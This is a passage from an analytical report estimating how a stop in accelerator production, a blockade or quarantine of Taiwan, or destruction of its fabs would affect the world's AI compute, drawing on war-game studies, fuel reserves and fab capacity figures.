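The next table counts running compute, since that is what users notice. It assumes that the pipeline supplies 8 more weeks of sales and chips take 13 weeks to install. Running compute therefore stays on its old trend for 21 weeks after the stop, then starts to decline.

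| Months after the stop | Running compute at 5% attrition (day of the stop = 100) | Running compute at 15% attrition | Share of trend at 5% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 135 | 100% |
| 6 | 161 | 159 | 89% |
| 12 | 157 | 147 | 48% |
| 24 | 149 | 125 | 14% |
| 36 | 142 | 106 | 4% |

With 5% annual attrition, the world would still have about 40% more running compute three years after accelerator production stopped than on the day it stopped. Running compute would not fall back to its starting level for nearly ten years, though the chips would be old by then and probably failing faster. With 15% annual attrition, running compute after three years would still be slightly above its starting level.

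The buffer is much shorter if the pipeline is small and attrition is high. If packaging also stops, leaving only 5 weeks of finished accelerators, and chips take half a quarter to install, running compute stays on trend for under 12 weeks. At 15% attrition, it would then fall below its starting level after about 22 months.

Companies that build AI models also have a reserve that the table leaves out, the compute they use for research and development. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on this in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Moving all of that compute to inference would roughly double what OpenAI could offer users, but it would end the company's research. Anthropic spent more than half on research and training that year, so it could in principle do the same.

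If demand kept growing, the same chips would soon fall short. Running compute would be 10% below trend about 25 weeks after the stop and half of trend after about 50 weeks. Ending research to double inference would delay that point by about seven months for a company whose demand was growing as fast as the stock had been before the stop.

Demand at the leading companies has been growing faster than that. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. A company that had planned to quadruple its compute in a year, and had no chips in the pipeline, would end the year with 24% of the compute it wanted. It might still be able to run very large training jobs, since those depend on how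 many existing chips it can bring together.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the simple case (3.3-fold growth, 5% attrition, no pipeline and no new supply) and changes one assumption at a time. In the partial-supply rows, surviving plants continue at a fixed share of the output they had on the day of the shock.

| Assumption changed | Share of trend after 12 months | Share of trend after 36 months | Stock after 36 months (start = 100) |
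|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple case) | 29% | 2.4% | 86 |
| Growth of 2.7 times a year | 35% | 4.4% | 86 |
| Growth of 4.1 times a year | 23% | 1.2% | 86 |
| Growth that slows, as described above | 39% | 13% | 86 |
| 1% attrition | 30% | 2.7% | 97 |
| 15% attrition | 26% | 1.7% | 61 |
| 5 weeks of pipeline | 32% | 2.7% | 97 |
| 14 weeks of pipeline | 40% | 3.3% | 120 |
| 10% of old output continues | 32% | 3.3% | 120 |
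| 50% of old output continues | 47% | 7.2% | 259 |

Over three years, the world's compute as a share of trend depends most on how fast compute would have grown without the shock. The share is more than ten times as high on the slowing path as with 4.1-fold growth, while the whole range of attrition rates changes it by a factor of 1.6. Over the first year, whether the stop is complete matters more. If half of the old output continued, the world would have 47% of trend instead of 29%.

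Attrition matters much more for keeping today's service, but a small amount of new supply could offset it. At 3.3-fold growth, the industry makes about 125 units of compute a year for every 100 in the stock, at the rate on the day of the stop. Replacing the 5% that fail or retire each year would take only about 4% of that output, and replacing 15% would take 12%. A few surviving plants could therefore hold the stock steady indefinitely if they could make all the parts of an accelerator or get them elsewhere, though the stock would fall far short of the old growth trend.

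### Whether better software could make up the difference

A fixed number of chips can do more each year, because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less compute and engineers find ways to run models faster on the same hardware. If these gains continued, a stock that shrank by 5% a year might still provide more AI service every year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers training up to 2023, so it is only a rough guide to how much work existing chips could do in 2027.

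More recently, Epoch AI reported that agentic inference grew 4.6-fold a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each H100e did about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. Much of that gain came from newer chips with more and faster memory, and that part would end if chip production stopped. The gain from software is therefore probably less than 1.8-fold.

If the 2.8-fold figure is right, the stock left after a year could do about 2.7 times (0.95 × 2.8) as much work as the stock did on the day of the stop. If users wanted 3.3 times as much of the same service, those chips could provide 81% of it. The objection would then be nearly right, and a complete stop would be a modest inconvenience for at least a year.

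But 3.3 is only the growth in compute, and AI companies were already getting these software gains at the same time. They used the gains to build better models and serve more people, and still wanted more compute. Without the stop, the world would have had 3.3 times as many H100e and the same software gains, so it could have done about nine times as much work. With the stop, existing chips would do 2.7 times as much, which is again 29% of trend.

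The objection's strength depends on what people would do with cheaper AI. If they were content with today's models, efficiency gains could cover most of the growth in demand for a year or two. If they kept asking for longer and harder tasks, as they have so far, software would help only if it improved faster than it would have without the shock. In the simple case, it would need to be about 3.5 times better after one year than it would otherwise have been, and 12 times better after two. Counting the pipeline and the chips awaiting installation lowers those figures to about 2.1 and 7.3.

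A shortage would give companies a strong reason to look for extra gains, but it would also make those gains harder to find. Researchers test new methods by training models, and companies would be most tempted to take compute from those experiments to serve paying users.

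## Quarantine and blockade of Taiwan

China could halt most of the world's accelerator production by controlling the ships and aircraft that serve Taiwan, without damaging any factories. The loss of compute would depend on whether chips could still leave by air, how long the island's fuel lasted, and how quickly the factories could restart afterwards.

### Who enforces each, and for how long

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) defines a quarantine as a law-enforcement operation to control sea or air traffic in a particular area, and a blockade as a military campaign to cut that traffic sharply. China's coast guard would lead a quarantine, and Beijing would probably announce stricter customs inspections without using the word quarantine. Ships bound for Taiwan would have to file declarations with Chinese authorities. Those that refused would risk boarding, fines and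 the loss of access to the Chinese market. CSIS thinks threats alone might persuade most shipping companies to comply.

CSIS developed scenarios for two such quarantines in 2024. *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* (Lin, Hart and colleagues), also from CSIS, describes three blockades. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) reports on 26 war games, set in 2028, that Cancian and his colleagues ran for CSIS.

| Study and scenario | Who enforces it | What stops | Assumed length |
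|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, limited quarantine | Coast guard and other civilian agencies | Ships to one main port that ignore the new rules | About a week |
| CSIS, full quarantine | The same agencies, with more ships | Ships to any port that ignore the new rules | Over two weeks |
| Lin and colleagues, blockade without strikes on the island | Navy, air force and coast guard, with or without sea mines | Ships and aircraft in an exclusion zone | Not given |
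| Lin and colleagues, all-out blockade | The whole military, after missile strikes | Ships and aircraft around the whole island | Months, with pauses for talks |
| Cancian, war games | Anything from coast guard boardings to full-scale war | Mainly ships | 20 weeks in most games |

A real operation might move from one row of the table to another. The Hoover Institution describes how a blockade could begin as a customs inspection. In 2026, while the United States was occupied with Iran, Continuum Economics was already tracking radio requests from the Chinese coast guard to merchant ships. The consultancy would call the operation a full quarantine once inspections, boardings, searches and seizures had all begun.

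CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* rates a quarantine as more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion. But a blockade could last much longer. Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which many experts thought China could sustain major operations against Taiwan for at least six months.

### Chips go by air and fuel by sea

Accelerators weigh very little for their value. The industry made roughly 35 million H100e in 2026, or about 15 million chips if each counts as 2.3 H100e, like Google's TPU v7. If each chip weighs 1 kg with its packing (an assumption), that is about 42 tonnes a day. Cancian puts the load of a C-17, an American military transport aircraft, at about 40 tons, so roughly one flight a day could carry the world's supply. Finished servers weigh many times more, but companies can assemble them outside Taiwan.

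Most of what goes into an accelerator is also light. A blank 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the 3.8 million leading-edge wafers of 2025 weighed about 500 tonnes before packing. HBM from South Korea, spare parts for machines and visiting engineers can come by air. Some chemicals and gases are harder to fly in because airlines restrict hazardous cargo.

Cancian concludes that the weight of imports would not limit chip production. It could continue through a blockade if three conditions held:

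- The plants have priority for electricity and water.
- Aircraft can still carry finished chips out.
- Civilian aircraft get permission to bring in hazardous materials, or military aircraft bring them.

A quarantine that covered only ships would leave the second and third conditions intact but still threaten the first, because Taiwan's fuel comes by sea. By Cancian's figures, the island burns about 156,000 tons of coal a day, several thousand times the weight of the accelerators it exports.

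In all three blockades Lin and colleagues describe, the exclusion zone covers aircraft as well as ships, so accelerators would pile up on the island. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Korea would stop arriving, and TSMC could package accelerators only until its stock ran out. Spare parts would stop arriving too, but the electricity supply would probably fail before they ran out.

### How long the electricity lasts

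Cancian puts Taiwan's reserves at 12 days of natural gas (Epoch AI's figure was 11), 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil. According to Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On*, the law will require 14 days of gas reserves by 2027.

Gas supplies about half of Taiwan's electricity and coal about 30%, according to a report by Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery described by Fox News. Epoch AI gives a lower share for gas, 30–40%. Gas has been replacing coal and nuclear power, which may explain part of the difference. Taiwan's large oil reserve helps less than its size suggests, because oil normally supplies only about 1% of the island's electricity.

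The Taipei Times (2026) reported in May, during the Hormuz closure, that no Qatari gas had reached the Yongan terminal in southern Taiwan since early March. Tankers from other countries could still dock, but a blockade would turn those away too.

To see how fast the island would run down, Cancian calculated what would happen if nothing at all got through.

| Week | What has run out | Electricity, share of normal | Chip plants |
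|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | Close to 100% | Normal |
| 3 | Gas | 73% | Normal, while other manufacturing halves |
| 9 | Coal | 24% | Virtually all stop |
| 21 | Oil | 17% | Stopped |

Chip plants last until week 9 because the calculation gives them priority over other industry. When the island has 40% of its normal electricity, they keep 56% of theirs, and at 20% they keep only 8%. These results are probably somewhat optimistic because they include Taiwan's last nuclear reactor, which supplied about 6% of capacity and closed in May 2025. Two extra weeks of fuel and strict rationing would delay each stage by about three weeks, and chip production would fall to half in week 12.

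The government would have to choose whether to keep TSMC running. The company normally uses 8% of Taiwan's electricity, which would be a third of the supply left once the coal ran out. Singleton and Montgomery warn that leaders might have to decide between hospitals and chipmakers. Domino Theory cites an analyst named Chao, who estimates that Taiwan could generate about 90 TWh over a year of blockade, a third of its normal use, if it met its 2027 targets for gas storage and renewable energy. TSMC's 2024 consumption would take 28% of that output.

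### What rationing does to half-made wafers

The number of wafers lost in a power cut depends on how much warning the fab gets. Fabs run vacuum pumps, clean-room air and chemical supplies day and night. If the electricity fails suddenly, the wafers inside the machines are usually scrap. Wafers between steps can wait in sealed boxes, but some steps have to follow one another within hours, before the exposed surface changes. Rolling blackouts would do more damage than a steady reduction in power of the same size, because each blackout would ruin another batch.

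A fab with a few days' notice could stop introducing new wafers and use its remaining electricity to finish those already in process. Finished wafers keep well, so they would be ready for packaging when the blockade ended. TSMC has not said how many wafers it would expect to save.

Restarting a fab takes time even when nothing has broken. Engineers have to clean the air to the required standard, recalibrate each machine and run test wafers before production resumes. In February 2021 a winter storm forced Samsung to shut its fab in Austin, Texas, and the plant took more than a month to return to normal output. Recovery from a shutdown of many fabs for several months could take longer, since they would all need engineers from the same vendors.

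After the restart, the production line has to fill up again:

weeks until sales recover = restart time + time in the fab + 10

The 10 is the usual lag in weeks between a finished wafer and a sale.

### Two worked cases

The first case is a three-month quarantine of shipping that reduces chip output. The second is a six-month blockade in which no accelerator leaves Taiwan. Both begin at the end of 2026.

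| Number used | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock at the start | 55 million H100e | Estimated |
| Growth without the shock | 3.3-fold a year, or 2.4-fold if spending slows | Estimated |
| Attrition | 5% a year | Assumed |
| Accelerators that depend on Taiwan | All | Assumed, slightly too high |
| Time a wafer spends in the fab | 13 weeks | Assumed |
| Fab output during the quarantine | 70% of normal | Assumed |
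| Restart after the blockade | 6 weeks for fabs, 4 weeks for packaging | Assumed |

The 70% figure is a guess that the war games make plausible. In one game, China's coast guard boarded ships while Taiwan's forces stayed in their own waters. Only 13% of the ships got through, and electricity fell below half of its normal level in week 9. If chip plants ran normally until then and lost 44–100% of their output in the last five weeks, they would average 62–83% of normal output over the three months.

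In the quarantine case, TSMC starts 30% fewer wafers and continues processing those already started. Sales stay steady throughout the quarantine, then fall by 30% from week 23 to week 36.

The blockade case has two versions. In the first, the fabs lose power at once, which ruins every wafer inside them. Only the 10 weeks' worth of dies and packages that had already left the fabs can become accelerators after the blockade ends. In the second, the fabs have electricity for eight weeks, as in Cancian's calculation, and use it to finish the wafers nearest completion. That adds another eight weeks' worth if their chemicals and gases last. In both versions, South Korea keeps making HBM, so memory is available when the packaging lines reopen.

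| Result | Quarantine, 3 months | Blockade, 6 months, wafers ruined | Blockade, 6 months, some wafers finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute lost in the first year, 3.3-fold growth | 10 million H100e | 117 million H100e | 103 million H100e |
| Compute lost in the first year, 2.4-fold growth | 6 million H100e | 71 million H100e | 61 million H100e |
| Weeks from the end of the closure until sales recover | 23 | 29 | 29 |
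| Share of trend one year after the start, 3.3-fold growth | 95% | 37% | 45% |
| Share of trend one year after the start, 2.4-fold growth | 95% | 48% | 55% |

The world loses 3–4 million accelerators in the quarantine and 27–51 million in the blockade, counted in chips as powerful as a TPU v7. A complete stop that lasted the whole year would leave 29% of trend with 3.3-fold growth. A six-month blockade does nearly as much damage because the production line takes more than six further months to refill, and the first accelerators made from new wafers go on sale in week 55.

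The lost output would be hard to make up later, since TSMC's 3 nm lines had no spare capacity. The blockade figures also do not include delays to new fabs, whose machines could not reach the island. Accelerators made outside Taiwan would reduce the loss a little.

A quarantine of one or two weeks, as in the CSIS scenarios, would cause almost no loss of compute, because the gas reserve would cover most or all of that time. If inspectors merely held finished accelerators at the airport for three months, buyers would get them late. Most of the lasting loss comes from wafers that the fabs never make.

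### Would China stop the chips?

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) expects that a quarantine could cover exports as well as imports. In ASPI's *The Taiwan scenarios 1*, China's coast guard claims a right to block certain goods in both directions. CSIS notes that China could target particular goods, and could control air traffic instead of shipping or alongside it. In the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, China targets TSMC directly. It disrupts traffic until the company's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, then offers to buy 51% of the company and, in return, protect Taiwan's trade.

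Others doubt that chips matter so much to Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) says that China wanted unification long before the AI boom and would want it even without TSMC. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that China could not keep the industry running after an invasion because it cannot replace American inputs.

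Both arguments concern China's reasons for taking the island. Even if China cared little about owning TSMC, it could still use the company's exports as leverage, and the Council on Foreign Relations itself says that the AI race has made the United States more dependent on Taiwan. But a quarantine appeals to China mainly because other countries would find it hard to answer with force. Cutting off America's accelerators would give Washington a strong reason to act, so a first quarantine would more likely leave air freight alone. The main risk to the fabs would then be a fuel shortage, which would happen if enough tanker owners were too afraid to send their ships.

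### Would the United States break the closure?

In a CSIS survey, only 13% of American experts and 9% of Taiwanese experts were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine. The Baker Institute thinks the United States would hesitate to fire the first shot against a blockade, though it might fight to stop an invasion.

The war games suggest that intervention would make a large difference to Taiwan's electricity supply. When Taiwan's own navy and air force attacked the boarding ships, electricity never fell below 61% and conditions returned to normal by week 14. Taiwan could not achieve the same result against submarines and mines, and by week 10 it had only a third of the electricity it needed. When American ships and aircraft helped against the submarines, full supply returned from week 7.

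Losses were far higher once China used all its forces at sea. American convoys restored the economy by week 13, but the United States lost 25 warships and 206 fighter aircraft, and 11% of the merchant ships that set out were permanently lost.

All of these recoveries would come well before the end of a six-month blockade. Power would return, but the airports might not reopen, since commercial cargo aircraft are unlikely to fly through a naval battle. A few military flights could carry the accelerators instead, if China did not shoot at the planes.

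An airlift could fly finished chips out of Taiwan much more easily than it could keep the fabs running. Cancian estimates that meeting only the most basic needs of Taiwan's people would take 860 flights a day and nearly all of America's long-range military transport aircraft. Even then, electricity might be at only 20% of normal, the level at which nearly all chip production stops. The airlift would also need bases in Japan and could work only if China did not launch a serious attack.

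### Would China spare its own supply?

Trade across the Taiwan Strait accounts for 37% of Taiwan's non-energy imports. Cancian's team first assumed that China would stop this trade, but after trade experts objected, the team allowed for the possibility that it would continue. Chinese factories put Taiwanese chips into cars and appliances worth far more than the chips. The Union similarly let the South ship cotton north during the American Civil War because Northern textile mills needed it.

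China could protect its own trade more easily under a quarantine than under a blockade. The Maritime Executive's *China's Opening Salvo Against Taiwan Will Likely Be a Partial Blockade* predicts that a quarantine would cause little or no disruption to Chinese shipping. A blockade could scare shipowners away from Chinese ports near the strait as well as Taiwan's, and most of the cargo that passes through the strait is Chinese.

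Continued trade with China would bring Taiwan's factories some of the materials they need, but it would not deliver accelerators to American buyers. China also has less to lose from a halt to TSMC's most advanced lines than from a halt to its older ones. Huawei has already lost direct access to TSMC, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries for advanced chips. If they adopt it, China would have one less reason to keep TSMC's advanced fabs supplied with electricity.

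## Destruction of Taiwan's leading-edge fabs

If a war destroyed every advanced fab and packaging plant in Taiwan, the rest of the world could make only about a tenth as many accelerators in the following year. Output would probably take four years or more to return to its old level, and by then buyers would have expected several times as much.

The world could lose Taiwan's leading-edge fabs through bombing, sabotage of the machines, or the permanent departure of the engineers. Sabotage would leave the buildings and clean rooms standing, which would save a year or two of construction. Engineers who got out could help run fabs elsewhere. The estimates below assume the worst case, in which the world loses the buildings, the machines and the people who run them.

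### What would be left

TSMC's six largest fab sites are all in Taiwan, according to its *fab capacity* page, and it has one 300 mm fab each in Arizona, Japan and Nanjing. Of those three, only the Arizona fab makes leading-edge wafers. Industrial Info, a market research company, estimates that the first Arizona fab makes 10,000–30,000 wafers a month.

A comparison with Intel suggests a figure near the middle of that range. TrendForce reports that Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona can process about twice as many wafers as TSMC's first fab there, and about as many as TSMC's first two combined. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post and a weaker source, puts Fab 52's maximum at around 40,000 wafers a month. If so, each of the two TSMC fabs could process about 20,000.

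| Site | Product | Wafers a month | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm logic | About 20,000 | Already in volume production |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm logic | About 20,000 when full | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2 nm logic | Not published | Machines arrive from September 2027 |
| TSMC Japan, fab 2 | 3 nm logic | Not published | Volume production in 2028 |
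| Intel, Fab 52 | Logic on Intel's 18A process | Up to 40,000 | Already producing |
| Samsung and other foundries | Logic at 5 nm and below | About 32,000 | – |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging | None yet | Opens in 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | Packaging | None yet | Mass production by 2028 |

The figure for Samsung and other foundries is a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of world supply in 2025 and may include some of Intel's wafers.

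Sources differ on some of the dates. The September 2027 date for fab 3 comes from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. If fab 3 takes as long as TSMC plans for fab 2, about three quarters from the first machines to volume production, it would start production in mid-2028. But Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* gives TSMC's target as the end of the decade. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists construction in Japan as stalled, while TSMC said in April that production there would begin in 2028.

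More capacity may be built outside Taiwan. TSMC wants its Arizona fabs to reach at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, but has set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that TSMC may also build a $22.6 billion fab in Texas if it gets a property tax break. Elon Musk aims to begin volume production at his Terafab project, also in Texas, in the second half of 2028, though he concedes the date is very uncertain.

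TSMC has nearly 20 plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Taiwan also makes nearly all of TSMC's 2 nm chips, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*.

Wafers made in the United States still depend on Taiwan for packaging. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that TSMC made its first dies for Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, in Arizona in mid-2026, but they had to be flown to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Amkor's first packaging plant near the Arizona fabs opens in 2027, according to Jacobs's *Apple is quietly assembling a US chip supply chain*. TSMC's own packaging plant is expected to reach mass production only by 2028, according to MForum.ru's *TSMC планирует построить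 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026). Until then, if Taiwan were lost, Arizona would have finished dies but few places to package them.

South Korea would still make most of the world's HBM, far more than the surviving packaging lines could use. One weak point is the base die, the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which connects it to the rest of the package. TSMC makes some base dies at 3 nm, so memory makers would need another source of them for the newest stacks.

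### How many accelerators the survivors could make

After the loss of Taiwan, packaging would be the scarcest input. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of packaging at close to 90%, so the other firms could sustain at most about 10% of the old output. Some of their lines are also in Taiwan, so 5–10% is a better estimate for the first months.

Intel could raise that figure. By the earlier EMIB-T estimates, Intel's packaging lines would equal 12–15% of TSMC's end-2026 capacity in 2027 and 31–35% in 2028. But Nvidia designed Blackwell for CoWoS and would have to redesign and retest the package to use Intel's lines. An average of 10% over the first year allows for a slow start and some help from Intel.

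If packaging were no obstacle and every wafer from TSMC's first Arizona fab went to accelerators, 20,000 wafers a month would make about 5 million accelerators a year. This uses the earlier die count of 21 two-die accelerators per wafer. The industry made about 15 million accelerators in 2026, counting each as 2.3 H100e. The Arizona fab alone could therefore sustain about a third of 2026 output, or 17–50% across the range of estimates for its size. These are upper limits because the die count assumes good yields.

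Making more accelerators in Arizona would mean taking wafers from other customers. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and AMD has already shipped millions of server processors made there. AI data centres need server processors too, so probably not all of the wafers could go to accelerators. If half did, accelerator output would be about a sixth of its previous level.

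Samsung and Intel could add about 70,000 wafers a month to Arizona's 20,000. The total exceeds the 60,000 a month that the 2026 accelerators needed by the same die count, so the world outside Taiwan has enough leading-edge wafers to match that year's accelerator output if fewer go to phones and PCs. But designers would need a year or longer to move their chips to Samsung's or Intel's processes, and even then the packaging lines could not handle that many dies.

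Arizona's output might also fall without support from Taiwan. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to send more staff to the United States to speed up clean-room work. In the third quarter of 2025, a power failure at a gas supplier stopped the Arizona fab for several hours. MForum.ru reports that TSMC had to scrap several thousand wafers, and attributes the incident partly to weaker operations than in Taiwan.

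### How long rebuilding would take

C.C. Wei's estimates for building a fab and bringing it to full output total three to five years. TSMC's record in Arizona supports this range, since the company announced its first fab there in 2020 and began volume production at the end of 2024. Starting with a finished building shortens the wait considerably, so the fab shells already built in Arizona would be the quickest places to add capacity.

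By the estimates above for 3 nm and 5 nm, plus Borecraft's rough figure of 90,000 wafers a month at 2 nm, TSMC's Taiwanese fabs make about 460,000 leading-edge wafers a month. Replacing all of that output would take 23 fabs the size of the first one in Arizona. Replacing only the accelerator wafers would take three, or perhaps five if the broader SemiAnalysis count of AI wafers is more accurate. Governments that gave accelerators priority could therefore restore AI chip output years before they restored the rest of the chip industry.

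EUV machines would be another bottleneck. Yadav and Reason cite a 2022 source for the claim that TSMC owned half of all ASML machines. If that share holds for the 314 EUV machines now in use, Taiwan has about 150. Replacing them would take ASML two to three years, assuming it made 50 to 80 a year and sent them all to the rebuilding effort. Replacing only the machines needed for AI chips, which account for a quarter of the wafers, would take less than a year. An analyst on TSMC's July earnings call said that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028.

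Process knowledge would be the hardest thing to replace. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because the fabs have to work closely with its researchers. It runs 4 nm in Arizona and will soon run 3 nm there, so those processes would survive with the American staff. The 2 nm process might not survive if the Taiwanese fabs were destroyed before Arizona adopted it. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full output.

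### Twenty months or fifteen years

Published estimates of the recovery time differ enormously. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites a report that gives other firms 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion that predicts a fall in world microprocessor production to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The post does not set out the reasoning behind either number, but arithmetic shows what each would require. If survivors keep a share s of the old output and increase it by a factor g each year, then:

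years to regain the old output = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g)

With 10% of output left:

| Yearly growth factor | Years to regain the old output | Where the growth rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.7 | Needed for a recovery in 20 months |
| 1.9 | 3.6 | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, end of 2024 to end of 2026 |
| 1.7 | 4.3 | Planned growth of TSMC's 2 nm and A16 capacity to 2028 (Borecraft) |
| 1.17 | 15 | Needed for a recovery in 15 years |

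The 20-month estimate makes sense only as a forecast of when Intel or Samsung might match TSMC's best process on lines they already have. They could not match its volume in that time, because a fab takes longer than 20 months to build. Intel's 40,000 wafers a month are less than a tenth of what Taiwan makes.

The 15-year estimate, by contrast, is too pessimistic if the destruction stays within Taiwan. The surviving fabs already make chips far more advanced than those of the early 2000s, and growth of 17% a year would be very slow for an industry with desperate customers. But a war that spread to South Korea and Japan, or cut off supplies of chipmaking machines and chemicals, could cause a loss on that scale.

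The middle rows are more plausible and match Wei's three to five years. But recovery would take more than seven years if survivors started at 5% and grew by half each year.

### Quarantine, blockade and destruction compared

The table below extends the quarantine and blockade cases to three years. The destruction case assumes that survivors make 10% of the old output in the first year and 1.9 times as much in each later year. All three cases start at the end of 2026 and assume 5% yearly attrition. In the slowing trend, AI spending rises in 2027 and then stays flat.

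| Result | Quarantine, 3 months | Blockade, 6 months | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator output lost at once | None (30% from week 23) | All | About 90% |
| Months from the start until output recovers | 8 | 13 | About 49 |
| Share of trend after 1 year, 3.3-fold growth | 95% | 37–45% | 32% |
| Share of trend after 1 year, slowing trend | 95% | 48–55% | 43% |
| Share of trend after 3 years, 3.3-fold growth | Over 99% | 94–95% | 5% |
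| Share of trend after 3 years, slowing trend | 99% | 82–84% | 21% |

Output recovers to its trend after a quarantine or blockade, but after destruction it returns only to its old level, which takes 49 months. Finished accelerators stored outside Taiwan could add about four points to the one-year figures for destruction.

After a year, buyers would be nearly as short of compute after a blockade as after destruction, but the difference would grow later. The world would lose roughly a year's worth of chips to a blockade, and that loss would become a smaller share of the total stock as the stock grew. ASML and other suppliers would also keep making machines during the closure, and TSMC could install them afterwards. If new fabs still opened six months late, output would remain about 12% below the slowing trend until TSMC caught up.

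Destruction would reduce the capacity that future growth builds on, so new machines would have to replace lost ones before adding to the total. In the third year, the surviving fabs would make 36% of the old output. Output on the slowing growth trend would by then be 2.9 times the old level, so actual output would be about 12% of trend. The world's stock of compute would keep falling towards that share of its own trend level as older chips wore out.

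The gap would close only if the rebuilt industry grew faster than the old one would have. If it grew 1.9-fold a year, against 1.3-fold for the old industry on its slowing trend, it would catch up in about the ninth year. Nobody has sustained such growth in chip capacity for that long, so for planning purposes the loss is permanent.

### Would Taiwan destroy the fabs itself?

Some American strategists have suggested that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invades. The threat might deter Beijing, and carrying it out would deny China the chips. Yadav and Reason argue that the threat would do little to stop an invasion, because China cares much more about Taiwan itself than about its chips.

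Carrying out the threat could also hurt Taiwan's defence. China could use propaganda to blame the destruction on "separatists" and damage Taiwanese morale. If Washington advised Taiwan to blow up the fabs, Taiwan might conclude that American forces were not coming. The United States would also have less reason to fight for the island once the fabs were gone. Yadav and Reason warn that the economic damage might be lasting, citing Japan's chip industry, which declined in the 1990s and has struggled to recover.

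Sabotage, which they rate as more credible, also seems to be what Taiwan prefers. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that if China seized the "golden hen", it would not "be able to lay golden eggs". Saboteurs could tamper with the electron beams, lasers or chemicals that make photomasks. Evacuating key engineers would be harder, because the organisers would have to identify those nobody could replace, and those engineers would have to be willing to return if needed.

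Destroying the fabs would rule out a quick recovery in the world's compute supply after a settlement. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might use Taiwanese production as leverage, perhaps to get export controls loosened. Intact fabs could resume exports after such a deal, much as they would after a blockade.

### Could China run captured fabs?

In the earlier example, a seized EUV fab without its vendors lost most of its output within a year. A captor would therefore need foreign parts and chemicals to keep arriving, and engineers from TSMC and ASML to keep working. Yadav and Reason say the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them.

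According to the forum post, China would probably struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's staff or train replacements after a war. Part of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in what a small number of people know. The post concludes that the main effect would be everyone losing access to Taiwan's chips.

However, China's chances of restarting captured fabs might improve with time. Yadav and Reason think that other countries would probably impose sanctions after an invasion but would be unlikely to keep them up, because of the cost to their own economies. If ASML's parts and engineers returned after a year or two, and enough TSMC staff had stayed, China could restart some lines much sooner than anyone could build new fabs. Chinese engineers at SMIC can keep an advanced line running with partial foreign support, though only at 7 nm and with machines that are easier to maintain.

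## Building larger training runs from accelerators that already exist

AI companies could train larger models for a while after losing Taiwan's fabs, because even the largest training runs use only 1–2% of the world's accelerators. A developer could make its next run bigger by using a larger share of the chips already in data centres. Its runs would stop growing when it could get no more of those chips.

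### The largest runs and sites

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform:

operations = chips × peak speed × running time × share of peak speed achieved

The largest known training run produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI (xAI is now SpaceXAI). Developers publish little about their newest models, so larger runs have probably taken place. Nesov (2026) estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026 in the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. That is how many operations 200,000 H100s would perform in three months at 40% of their peak speed. He infers this from the electricity that AI companies had in late 2025, so the figure is an educated guess. A comment under another post, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives about 10²⁷, but it relies on the same reasoning.

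Those 200,000 chips were about 1.3% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Nesov expects the models of 2027 to be trained on a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By his figures, that is about 1 million H100e, or 1.8% of the 55 million estimated for the end of 2026.

The largest sites are only a little bigger than that. The Colossus 2 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the others are Epoch AI's projections for each site by the month shown.

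| Site | Users | Compute | Share of 55 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1.5 million H100e | 2.7% |
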